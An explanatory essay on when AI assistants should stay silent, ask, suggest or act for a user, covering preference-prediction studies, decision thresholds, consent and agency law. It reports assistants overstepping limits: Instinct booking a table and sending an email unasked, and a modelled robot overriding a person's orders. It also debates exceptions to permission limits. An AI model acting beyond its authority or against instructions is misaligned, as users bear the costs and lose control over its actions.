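The 85% figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own accuracy when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers and her agent matches 68% of her answers, the agent scores 85%.

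The division makes sense because it would be unfair to expect an agent to match someone's answers more reliably than she repeats them herself. But it makes a weak predictor look better than it is unless you also know how accurate simple guessing would be.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in an earlier study. Each participant talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers also gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and description of ideal AI behaviour, and had it repeat the experiment as a stand-in for that person. In one version, the stand-in held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them. In another, it read the participant's real conversations and then ranked the chatbots.

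| Way of predicting a participant's favourite | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Stand-in that held its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Always naming the most popular chatbot | about 33% |
| Stand-in that read the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings from the same session | 68.8% |

The 33% is a rough estimate based on the odds that Kirk and colleagues report for each chatbot. If it is right, a stand-in that knew a participant's age, values and stated wishes was no better at picking her favourite than someone who knew nothing about her.

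Dividing by self-consistency would hide this. The better stand-in would score 58% (40.1/68.8), but a random guess would score 36%. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and the participant's own consistency is 1, the stand-in scored about a third.

The stand-ins predicted the group very well, with overall preferences among the four chatbots that correlated with people's at 0.98 or higher. A company choosing one chatbot to offer everybody could have learned a lot from them, but an assistant acting for one person needs to know how that person differs from everybody else. GPT-4o is now an old model and newer ones may be better at this, but the same two comparisons would apply to them.

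Kirk and colleagues trained one chatbot on each participant's own past ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. Participants chose the individually trained chatbot's first reply as their favourite 31.8% of the time and the pooled chatbot's 28.5% of the time. After full conversations, they rated the two only 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from learning what people like in general. A chatbot that received a description of the participant in its instructions did worse than an ordinary one with no personal information, largely because it wrote shorter replies.

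Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to use their explicit judgments or stated preferences than to infer their preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits. The average acceptability ratings were 74 and 53 out of 100, respectively.

### How long a preference lasts

A correct prediction can become wrong before the system acts on it, because people's preferences can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same, but about 30% of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to foresee.

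Two recent studies seem to disagree about how quickly everyday preferences change. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 participants the description of ideal AI behaviour that each had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. They agreed even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, found that preferences changed much more in much less time. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences analysed, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

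The figure depends heavily on the three-point threshold. It would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four. Some of the movement is probably also noise, since people often rate the same thing differently even when nothing has happened to them. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so the exact rate may not hold for other people.

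The two results are compatible because the studies asked about different kinds of preferences. Kirk and colleagues asked about a broad description of how an AI should behave. Li and colleagues asked only about particular preferences that participants themselves thought an upcoming event might change. The same person can want honest answers from an AI for years and lose her taste for crowded restaurants within two weeks.

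Agreeing with an old statement is also easier than reproducing an old rating. Almost half of the participants in PRISM-X edited their descriptions when given the chance, although most of the edits were small. Even in the 13-week study, fewer than one-fifth of events produced a shift of the size Li and colleagues were looking for.

An assistant should therefore trust some old preferences more than others. The traveller's wish to see the full price before paying will probably last for years. Her willingness to leave at six in the morning might end when she has a child, and she may never think to tell her assistant.

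### Whether models notice a change

To test this situation, Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, in which life events sometimes changed what a user wanted. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The model must pick which of five replies suits her current preference, and one of the wrong replies suits her old one.

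The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. The researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations. This removed questions where the obvious reply was right, so models could score below chance. When models made a mistake, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from evenly spread errors.

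On average, the models got 25.1% of questions right when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't. This small gap suggests that most models struggled mainly to work out what a user wanted from a very long history, rather than to keep up with changes. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that models followed preferences less well as conversations grew longer and users' hints became less explicit.

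In a smaller test by Li and colleagues, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, often failed to infer that a user's preference had changed, even when they didn't have to search for the evidence. The test used 200 questions about changed preferences. Giving the models only the relevant conversations didn't improve their scores, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 27% to 49% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 69%.

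People could usually infer the new preference from the old one and the conversation about the event. In a sample of 60 questions, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference 87% of the time. But the annotators knew they were looking for the effect of an event. Going by the 13-week study, an assistant that assumed a large change after every new experience would be wrong most of the time. A promotion is a reason to doubt that the new chief executive still enjoys Socratic discussion, and when an assistant has such a doubt, it is often sensible to check.

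In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether models check uncertain preferences before acting on them. They first showed people conversations and asked which kind of reply they preferred. When the user had stated a preference and nothing had since cast doubt on it, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When later remarks made the preference uncertain, they chose that reply only 8.5% of the time, and most people wanted the assistant to ask, confirm that the old preference still held, or offer a range of options.

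The eight language models that Dey and colleagues tested changed their behaviour much less. They mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of the uncertain cases, and in 52% of the cases where the user had revealed a new one. When the models only had to pick from four written replies, they chose a suitable one in 82% of uncertain cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When they wrote their own replies, only 37% were suitable. They wrote a question or a cautious suggestion 95% of the time when the researchers told them to, but they seldom decided for themselves that one was needed.

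## Choosing between silence, a question, a suggestion and an action

If the traveller's assistant is 82% sure that she wants the earliest seat, it still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. The answer depends on how much a right booking would help her, how much a wrong one would harm her, and how much trouble it would be to ask. Designers still teach a rule for weighing these factors, which Eric Horvitz developed at Microsoft in the 1990s while building a calendar assistant.

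### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Outlook that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked whether she wanted help if it was in the middle range, and opened her calendar and filled in the appointment if it was high. She could correct the entry before saving it, so even this last response was closer to a suggestion than to an action.

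The rule behind this compares expected utilities. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting and staying silent each have two possible outcomes, depending on whether she does:

EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

EU(silent) = *p* × *u*(silent, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(silent, unwanted)

The system should act when the first sum is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the action threshold:

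*p*\* = *L*/(*L* + *B*)

Here *B* is how much better acting is than silence when she wants the action, and *L* is how much worse it is when she doesn't. If *L* is twice *B*, the system should act only when it is more than two-thirds sure she wants the action.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window bothers a user more when she is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and less when she has plenty of room on a large screen. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold falls. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly.

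Asking a question is a third option, with one utility if the person wants the action and another if they don't. Both usually fall between the utilities of acting and staying silent. A needless question annoys people less than a needless action, but when they want the action, asking first is slower than doing it. This gives two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. In *AI as Design Material*, a 2026 lecture for design students, Mutlu notes that LookOut never became a product but finds the same pattern in Google Maps. The app reroutes drivers around a closed road, asks whether they want a route that would save five minutes, and otherwise just shows the traffic.

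### The cancelled flight in numbers

Suppose the right booking is worth 10 to the traveller and the wrong one is worth −20, in arbitrary units. If she wants the seat, asking first is worth only 6, because the message may wake her and someone else may take the seat before she replies.

| Option | She wants the earliest seat | She doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
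| Ask | +6 | −1 | 7*p* − 1 |
| Book | +10 | −20 | 30*p* − 20 |

Asking is better than silence when *p* is above 0.14, and booking is better than asking when *p* is above 0.83. An assistant that can't ask should book when *p* is above 0.67. Being able to ask therefore raises the threshold for booking, because booking has to be better than asking, not just silence.

The second threshold depends heavily on what a mistake would cost.

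| Cost of a wrong booking | Booking beats asking above |
|---|---|
| 2 (free cancellation) | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

An assistant can therefore learn more about whether to book from the cancellation terms than from another year of her travel history.

Under a common assumption about how consistent people are, her three earlier bookings gave a probability of 95%. At that probability the assistant should book, because booking is worth 8.5 and asking 5.7. Allowing for the chance that her habits on work trips don't carry over to a holiday lowered the probability to about 82%, where asking is worth 4.7 and booking 4.6. When two options are this close, it hardly matters which one the assistant picks, but a large error in the probability can lead to a much worse choice. If the airline's app had preselected the earliest seat each time, the right probability would have been about 54%.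 An assistant that used 95% would then make a booking with an expected value of −3.8, when asking would have been worth +2.8.

Horvitz's diagram leaves out suggestions that interrupt nobody. Suppose the assistant can leave a completed booking form for the traveller to find when she wakes. The form is worth only +4 if she wants the seat, because the seat may be gone by then, and −0.2 if she doesn't. The best option is now silence if the probability that she wants the seat is below 0.05, the form from 0.05 to 0.29, a question from 0.29 to 0.83, and a booking above 0.83.

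The options need not come in that order, and some may not be useful. Suppose being woken at three in the morning would upset her so much that asking was worth only +1 if she wanted the seat and −3 if she didn't. Asking would then never be the best choice, and the assistant should stay silent when *p* is below 0.05, leave the form when it is between 0.05 and 0.77, and book when it is higher. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that when each option's value is a straight line in *p*, the best choice can change only where two lines cross, and an option whose line is always below some other line is never the best choice.

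### When the probabilities are wrong

Horvitz's rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that when a system is 80% sure, it turns out to be right about 80% of the time. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested what happens without them. Their system estimates separately whether a person needs help and whether she would accept an offer of it, and makes the offer if

*p*(accept) ≥ *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *p*(need) × *C*(missed help))

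where each *C* is the cost of that kind of mistake. If the two costs are equal, the system should be at least 53% sure of acceptance when it is 90% sure of the need, and at least 83% sure when the need is only 20% likely.

The study tested several thresholds on recorded activity from coding, writing and daily life, using an 8-billion-parameter model not trained for the task. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each moment called for help, and their decisions matched those of human volunteers 89% of the time.

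| Threshold | Wanted help that it offered | Offers that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92% | 28% |
| From the costs alone | 39% | 40% |
| From the costs and the estimated need | 72% | 32% |

The crude fixed threshold worked better than the one based on costs alone, which let far fewer offers through but left a worse selection. A stricter threshold should improve the selection, so this result suggests that the model's high probabilities were no more trustworthy than its middling ones. After Fu and colleagues trained the model to estimate both probabilities and corrected its remaining overconfidence, the full system offered 99% of the wanted help, and 23% of its offers were unwanted. When offers depended only on the trained model's estimate of acceptance, 62.5% were unwanted. The researchers attribute this to people often accepting useful suggestions that come at a bad time.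 Acceptance is therefore a poor substitute for need, even though it is much easier for a company to record.

### The value of waiting

The first table in the flight example gives silence a value of 0, as if an assistant that said nothing now could never speak again. In fact it can ask at seven, when the traveller is awake. Tang and colleagues include this in the value of silence. They write *Q*(*a*) for the expected value of choosing option *a* now and making the best choices afterwards, with later benefits and costs discounted, and compare silence with the best of the other options:

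Δ = max *Q*(ask, suggest or act) − *Q*(silent)

The system should speak or act only if Δ is positive, and stay silent if there is a tie.

Suppose a message at seven would bother the traveller so little that waiting to ask is worth +9 if she wants the seat and it is still available, and 0 otherwise. If the chance that the seat lasts until seven is *s*, waiting is worth 9*ps*.

| Chance that the seat lasts until seven | Asking now beats waiting above | Booking now is best above |
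|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 90% | never | 0.91 |

If the seat will probably still be available when she wakes up, the assistant has no reason to wake her, however confident it is about what she wants, and it needs to be more confident before it books without asking. The time of day and the speed of sales change the decision even though they are not evidence of what she wants.

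Many systems estimate the probability that a person needs help and step in when it exceeds a fixed threshold. Tang and colleagues show that this rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the value of stepping in rises with the probability of need, and everything else about the action stays the same or is already averaged into the calculation. Both conditions may fail when an assistant rebooks a cancelled flight. A 90% probability that the traveller needs help might justify booking a refundable fare but not a non-refundable one. And as the assistant becomes more certain that the airline has cancelled her flight, it also becomes more likely that the airline has already rebooked her, in which case a second booking would be a nuisance.

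The harm done by interrupting someone, or by missing a chance to help, can change while the assistant waits. Fu and colleagues treat both harms as constant but acknowledge that a missed chance does more harm as a deadline approaches, and that an interruption does less once someone is visibly stuck. Horvitz's team measured one such effect by recording how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves. People spent more time on longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offers to match.

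Silence can affect the person as well as the task. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models an assistant that chooses at each step whether to show advice, while the person's engagement, which the assistant can't see, goes up or down. The assistant simulates how the person might respond to each choice over several steps and picks the one with the best total outcome over those steps, so it can withhold advice that would help now if giving it would do more harm later. The results come from simulated people, so they depend on the model's assumptions about how engagement works.

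### The value of a question

If the traveller could instantly and effortlessly tell the assistant whether she wanted the seat, it would book when she said yes and do nothing when she said no, which is worth 10*p* on average. Without her answer, it can only choose whichever of booking and doing nothing is better on average. The value of her answer is the difference between these two results, and the assistant should ask only if that value is greater than the trouble of answering. At *p* = 0.67, where the assistant would otherwise be undecided, her answer is worth 6.7. At 0.95 it is worth 1, and at 0.99 only 0.2, because the assistant would almost certainly have done the right thing anyway.

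A question is worth nothing to a decision if no answer could change it. Suppose the assistant could ask, "Is this trip like your last three?" It thinks there is a 70% chance that she would say yes. A yes would make it 95% sure that she wants the early seat, and a no would leave it 50% sure. If a wrong booking costs 20, the assistant should book after a yes but not after a no, and the question is worth 1.5 before subtracting the burden of asking her. With free cancellation, it should book after either answer, so the question is worth 0 even though the assistant would learn more about what she wants.

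Tang and colleagues add that a question can also be worth asking because it is polite, helps the relationship or can obtain permission. If an assistant is 99% sure of the traveller's wishes but has no authority to spend her money, it would learn almost nothing more about what she wants by asking "Shall I book it?", but her answer could authorise the booking.

A common approach is to keep asking questions until the system is sure enough what the person means. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a method that considers how much the answers would improve the response. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user means and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under every guess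 and estimates how much better its response would be. It then subtracts a penalty for the words the user would have to read and write, and asks only if asking still scores higher than responding immediately.

On ambiguous factual questions, a small model using REVOIR reached its best score for correctness, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. A version that asked whatever would most reduce its uncertainty went up to 9 questions and stayed below 0.54. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as a system that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions. When REVOIR also had examples of other users' preferences, it did about six percentage points better than the system that always asked. The users in these experiments were language models, which don't get tired of questions, so asking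 fewer might matter more with people.

REVOIR also asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. When the factual task allowed corrections, it needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total, compared with 6.9 for the version that only tried to reduce uncertainty, and scored almost the same (0.57 against 0.58). The same reasoning applies to the free-cancellation case. If the traveller can undo a booking with one tap, making the booking and telling her still lets her decide, provided that she sees the message before the cancellation period ends.

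Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Given more time to think, these models generally asked fewer questions. They seem to have used the extra time to improve their answer to one interpretation of the request, without checking whether that interpretation was right.

### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

An assistant that is 95% sure should book, according to the arithmetic so far, but that arithmetic ignores the fact that the traveller has never said it may spend her money. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for acting without permission. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats interruptions this way, maximising the value of the system's help minus a weighted penalty for interrupting. If an unauthorised booking carried a penalty of 5, even a certain guess would be worth only 5, and the assistant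 would ask instead. But if this were the last flight that would get her to her sister's wedding, the right booking might be worth 100, and asking only 60 because she may not wake up in time. The penalty would reduce 100 to 95, and the assistant would still book without her permission.

Tang and colleagues reject this approach for permission. Before comparing any values, their system removes the options that it may not take, which leaves an admissible set:

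*A*(admissible) = { *a* : *a* is permitted by κ, and P(*loss from a* > *H*) ≤ ε }

The first condition refers to κ, the record of what the person has authorized. The second rules out any action with more than a small probability ε of causing a loss greater than *H*. The system then picks the best of the remaining options. If the record doesn't cover purchases, the system can't make the booking, whether it is 95% or 99.9% confident in its prediction, even with the wedding at stake. Asking for permission and preparing the form can still be admissible.

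The second condition can rule out an action even when it has the highest expected value. In the non-refundable fare example, a wrong booking costs 200. Suppose *H* is 150 and ε is 1%. If the assistant is 98.5% sure, booking has a higher expected value (6.9) than asking (5.9). But the chance of losing 200 is 1.5%, which is above the 1% limit, so the assistant must not book this fare even if it has permission to buy tickets.

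The first condition looks wrong in some cases. Suppose the traveller is on her way to a hospital for a kidney transplant. Her phone is off, one seat is left on the last flight that would get her there, and the fare is refundable. The assistant may send her a message, but she won't read it in time. It would be hard to defend a human assistant who let the seat go because nobody had ever mentioned cancellations. An absolute limit applies regardless of the stakes, so here the assistant would have to risk her missing the transplant to avoid a refundable charge.

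But the assistant has to recognise such cases, and it will often be wrong when it thinks it has found one. Suppose that one cancellation in 1,000 is a real emergency and that the assistant always spots it, but also mistakes 1% of ordinary cancellations for emergencies. About ten of every eleven exceptions it makes will then be errors. Even so, if making an exception for the real emergency does 1,000 units of good and each error does 20 units of harm, the exceptions do much more good than harm.

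The sum leaves out the value of the limit itself. People may be willing to connect a payment account because they know that the assistant can't spend from it without permission, and they lose that assurance if the assistant can decide for itself when to make exceptions. An assistant that relies on the sum can also justify almost anything with an unlikely disaster. If the loss of the traveller's career is valued at 100,000, a 0.1% chance that a missed flight would end it adds 100 to the case for booking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* identifies this as a general problem, in which tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate a decision. It adds that moral constraints don't avoid the problem, because a tiny chance of breaking a very weighty one can dominate in the same way.

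Much of the disagreement disappears if people can authorize exceptions in advance. Fall detection on the Apple Watch, one of the examples in Mutlu's lecture, asks the wearer whether she is all right and calls the emergency services after 60 seconds. By turning this feature on, she has given permission for a call she may be unable to approve at the time. The traveller could likewise authorize any refundable rebooking when the assistant can't reach her. Advance permission doesn't help people who never thought to give it, and some of them will miss flights they would badly have wanted to catch. That seems acceptable for ordinary purchases, since a single question during setup would prevent most such cases, but it is harder to accept when the decision concerns a transplant.

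A more general objection to absolute limits concerns risk. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that theories giving some reasons infinitely more weight than others run into trouble when it is uncertain whether such a reason applies. They risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, becoming absurdly demanding, or permitting each of two acts while forbidding the pair. A strict rule against overreach could have any of these problems. If the rule applied only when overreach was certain, it would almost never apply. If it applied whenever there was any chance of overreach, the assistant could hardly do anything, since even "Get me to the conference by Thursday" leaves some doubt about what the traveller has authorized.

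A cut-off such as ε avoids both extremes but leads to Huemer's third problem. With a 1% limit, an assistant could take a hundred separate actions, each with a 0.9% chance of causing a severe loss, and have a 60% chance of causing at least one. Tang and colleagues cap the total for ordinary burdens such as interruptions, but apply the severe-risk limit to one action at a time. A cap on total risk would fix this, but today's decision would then depend on how much risk the assistant took last week.

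The same limit can also make it better not to find out more. Suppose ε is 5%, and a booking gains 10 if it goes well but has a 4% chance of losing 100. The booking is within the limit and worth 5.6 on average. A free check would show, with equal probability, that the true risk is 2% or 6%. At 2%, the assistant books, which is worth 7.8. At 6%, booking would still be worth 3.4, but it exceeds the limit, so the assistant gets 0. Checking first is therefore worth 3.9 on average, less than the 5.6 from booking without checking. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an early example of this effect, in which perfect information was even worse than partial information. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, returned to the difficulty of explaining what information is worth under limits of this kind. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that free information can't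 lower the expected value of the best choice, but their proof assumes that the information leaves the available actions unchanged, whereas here learning that the risk is 6% rules out booking.

The permission condition is easier to defend, because whether the assistant has permission doesn't depend on its estimates. The severe-risk condition does depend on them, and is better understood as a safety margin that developers should adjust than as a line that it would be wrong to cross.

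### When inferred preferences beat orders

So far the traveller has given no order, but she could give one that conflicts with what the assistant has inferred about her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the researcher who led the Twitter study, shows that obeying such an order can serve a person less well than acting on the inference. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. She knows what she values and the robot doesn't, but she sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve her values best. Her orders follow the same kind of formula as the traveller's bookings. The robot can follow each order, or use all her orders so far to estimate what she values and do whatever scores best on that estimate.

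Milli and colleagues prove that the second robot, if it has the right model of her and uses its evidence perfectly, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better unless she is perfectly rational, in which case the two behave identically. Any one order may be a mistake, but the robot can average out her mistakes over a long series of orders. The gain comes entirely from disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what she values.

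In the flight example, the assistant is 95% sure that the traveller prefers the earliest seat when she tells it to book the later one. If it treats her order as one more choice, no more reliable than the others, its confidence falls only to 88%. That is still above the 83% threshold for booking without asking, so it would buy the early seat against her instructions. She would have to give the order three times in total to bring its confidence down to 50%. Buying the early seat would help her if she gave the order by mistake, but if she is going on holiday and wants to sleep, the assistant would be overruling her because it didn't know that her reasons had changed.

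Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error with a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person used to judge the options. The robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that followed every order. An assistant is therefore safer if it considers too many possible reasons for a choice than if it considers too few.

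They also propose a way for the robot to notice that its model of the person's preferences is missing something. One common method of estimating preferences picks the values that make the person's orders most likely. A robot using this method should almost always agree with the first order it receives, because some set of values will nearly always make a single order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have agreed with each order if that order had come first. If it would not have agreed almost every time, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them in the long run when it wasn't.

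The robot in this model can't ask questions, and disobeying does no harm apart from the occasional bad result. A real assistant could reply, "You usually take the early one. Are you sure?", which would catch most slips without overruling anyone. Milli and colleagues recommend that even robots that can't ask err on the side of obedience for now, because their models of people will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. An assistant acting unasked is even less protected against a wrong model, because it has no order from which it could learn that this trip is different.

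## What counts as permission

A rule against acting without permission is unclear unless it's clear what counts as permission. The traveller could say "Book it" when the flight is cancelled. She could also have agreed to rebookings months earlier, or given an order that her assistant can't follow without buying a ticket. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish several kinds of consent, including some in which the person never agrees to anything.

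| Kind of consent | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | She says yes to this particular act | She taps "Approve" on a seat on the 7:10 |
| Standing | She agreed earlier to all acts of a certain kind | She has switched on automatic rebooking for refundable fares |
| Implied | Something else she said or did includes the act, on any reasonable reading | She says "Get me on the 7:10", and the assistant pays with her saved card |
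| Presumed | A rule or custom treats people as agreeing in such cases unless they object | A sensor detects a burst pipe while the owner is on a flight, and her assistant calls a plumber |
| Hypothetical | Somebody believes that she would say yes if asked | The assistant books the earliest seat because she took it the last three times |

Express, standing and implied consent are permission, because each starts from something the person did. Presumed and hypothetical consent are predictions, though presumed consent is at least based on a rule that people can find out about and sometimes opt out of.

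Implied consent is the easiest kind to read too much into. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) describes how the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct, a personal AI assistant, to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, which left Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee. Someone who asks about open tables probably wants dinner, but the request doesn't imply permission to book, since an assistant can find a table without booking it. The traveller's case is different because the assistant can't get them on the 7:10 without paying for a ticket.

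### Why a predicted yes is not a yes

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. His example was a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. Nobody made him that offer, and it would be absurd to force him to sell for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to it on Monday.

The man's circumstances changed between Monday and Wednesday, but suppose a prediction is perfectly accurate. Your neighbour borrows your car for an hour while you are out, after correctly predicting that you would have lent it. Many people would still object. When you say yes, you change what your neighbour may do, and you could have said no for a bad reason or for none. If an accurate prediction could replace your answer, people who know you well would need your agreement less than strangers do.

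Asking the traveller can bring out things the assistant didn't think to predict. When asked about the earliest seat, she might agree as long as it isn't a middle seat, or mention that her meeting has moved to Friday. A sceptic could reply that the question is a formality, since it disturbs her sleep and gains her nothing if she gets the same seat either way. That would be a good objection if assistants could predict everything she might say.

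If 1,000 assistants each book a seat without asking, and each traveller had a 95% chance of saying yes, about 50 travellers will get a seat they would have refused. These are the people who most needed to be asked, and they would find it hard to complain because nobody can prove what they would have said.

Other people also need to know what she agreed to. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a banking conference discussion of how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. A record of the shopper's consent could settle a payment dispute in a way that a predicted probability of consent couldn't.

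All of this matters least when an act is trivial, reversible and private. Few people would want an assistant to ask where to file each receipt. If it puts one in the wrong folder, the person loses a few seconds, and nobody else has seen or relied on what it did. If she notices, she can move the receipt back, so she can still refuse after the fact.

An act can pass some of these tests and fail another. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton found that Instinct had sent an email in her name without consulting her. She called the email innocuous, but it was neither reversible nor private, and Vogel treats it as a breach of trust. Reading someone's private messages changes nothing on their phone, but they can't take back whatever the assistant's maker has recorded.

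### What the law accepts

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, which American courts often follow, an agent is someone who acts on a client's behalf. She has actual authority if she reasonably believes, based on what the client has conveyed to her, that the client wants her to act. This authority can be express or implied. Implied authority covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the job, so an agent hired to rent out a flat can usually advertise it without a separate instruction.

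Under this test, the agent's belief about the client's wishes has to rest on something the client conveyed to her, so a good prediction alone is not enough. The traveller made her three earlier bookings herself, so the assistant could learn nothing from them about its own authority. It would be different if the assistant had made those bookings unasked and she had seen them and let them stand, because acquiescence can give an agent implied authority to do the same again. Agency law is looser here than the permission ledger that Tang and colleagues propose, which changes only after a verified act of consent.

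Even if an agent lacks authority, a business can hold the client to the deal if her own conduct led it to reasonably believe the agent had authority. The Restatement also treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract that no human has reviewed. An airline that received the traveller's card details from her assistant would therefore have a good argument for keeping her money.

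Engineers also have to distinguish access from authority. An airline can see that the card an agent uses works, but not whether the cardholder authorized the purchase. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a specific request. They want systems to check the agent's authority for each act as it happens.

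European law is stricter about silence, at least when a company wants something from a consumer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be given by a statement or a clear affirmative act, and its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in 2019 to Planet49, whose online lottery used a pre-ticked box for accepting cookies.

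The EU's Consumer Rights Directive applies similar rules to payments. If a trader adds an extra charge through a preselected option, the consumer can reclaim it. If a trader sends her goods she never ordered, she doesn't have to pay for them, and her failure to reply doesn't count as consent.

These rules would stop a shop from sending the traveller a suitcase and a bill because its model predicted that she would buy one. They protect her less from her own assistant, because if it orders the suitcase, the shop can say that it received an order, so the goods were not unsolicited. This argument would be much weaker if the same company ran both the shop and the assistant, since the order would in effect have come from the seller.

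Civil-law countries, such as Germany and France, also have a doctrine for helping people nobody can reach. Roman lawyers called it *negotiorum gestio*, and it is now sometimes called benevolent intervention in another's affairs. The usual example is a neighbour who has a burst pipe repaired while the owner is away. Under the German Civil Code, the neighbour must act in the owner's interest and in line with her actual or presumed wishes. If he does, he can recover his expenses. He must tell her as soon as he can and wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. If he should have realised that she would object, he is liable for any damage, even if he did the work carefully.

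Here a prediction can justify an act nobody authorized, but only under certain conditions. Under one condition in the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules European academics published in 2009, a person has no reasonable ground for intervening if he had a reasonable opportunity to discover the other person's wishes and didn't take it. English courts have reached a similar result without a general doctrine of intervention. In 1921, a court held the Great Western Railway liable for selling a merchant's deteriorating tomatoes during a strike, because the railway could have contacted him first.

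On this approach, an assistant that can wake the traveller with a phone call can hardly justify booking without calling her. If her phone is off and the last seat is her only way to reach a transplant, the doctrine favours booking it. This is a more attractive answer to the transplant case than an absolute limit gives, and it doesn't require pretending that she gave permission.

But an AI assistant charges the traveller's card, so she bears the financial risk. The neighbour has a reason to be careful because he pays the plumber himself and might never get the money back. The doctrine also requires the intervener to act mainly for the other person's benefit, and an assistant may not meet that requirement when a company earns a commission.

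### Official guidance in 2026

Regulators have so far written more about who is responsible for an AI agent than about what counts as permission. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published in March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. It also said that businesses should make sure their agents properly obtain any consents that consumer law requires. Firms that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

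That guidance mostly concerns agents that deal with a firm's customers, for example by handling refunds, so it applies more directly to the airline's chatbot than to the traveller's assistant. On 30 October the CMA and three other UK regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* describes the statement as covering how existing law applies to these agents. In April the regulators' joint forum had said that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

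In November the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the four, published its own guidance. Its main concern, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or invest. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation, meaning the regulator's approval of the firm. An authorised firm could still make a payment that its customer never agreed to.

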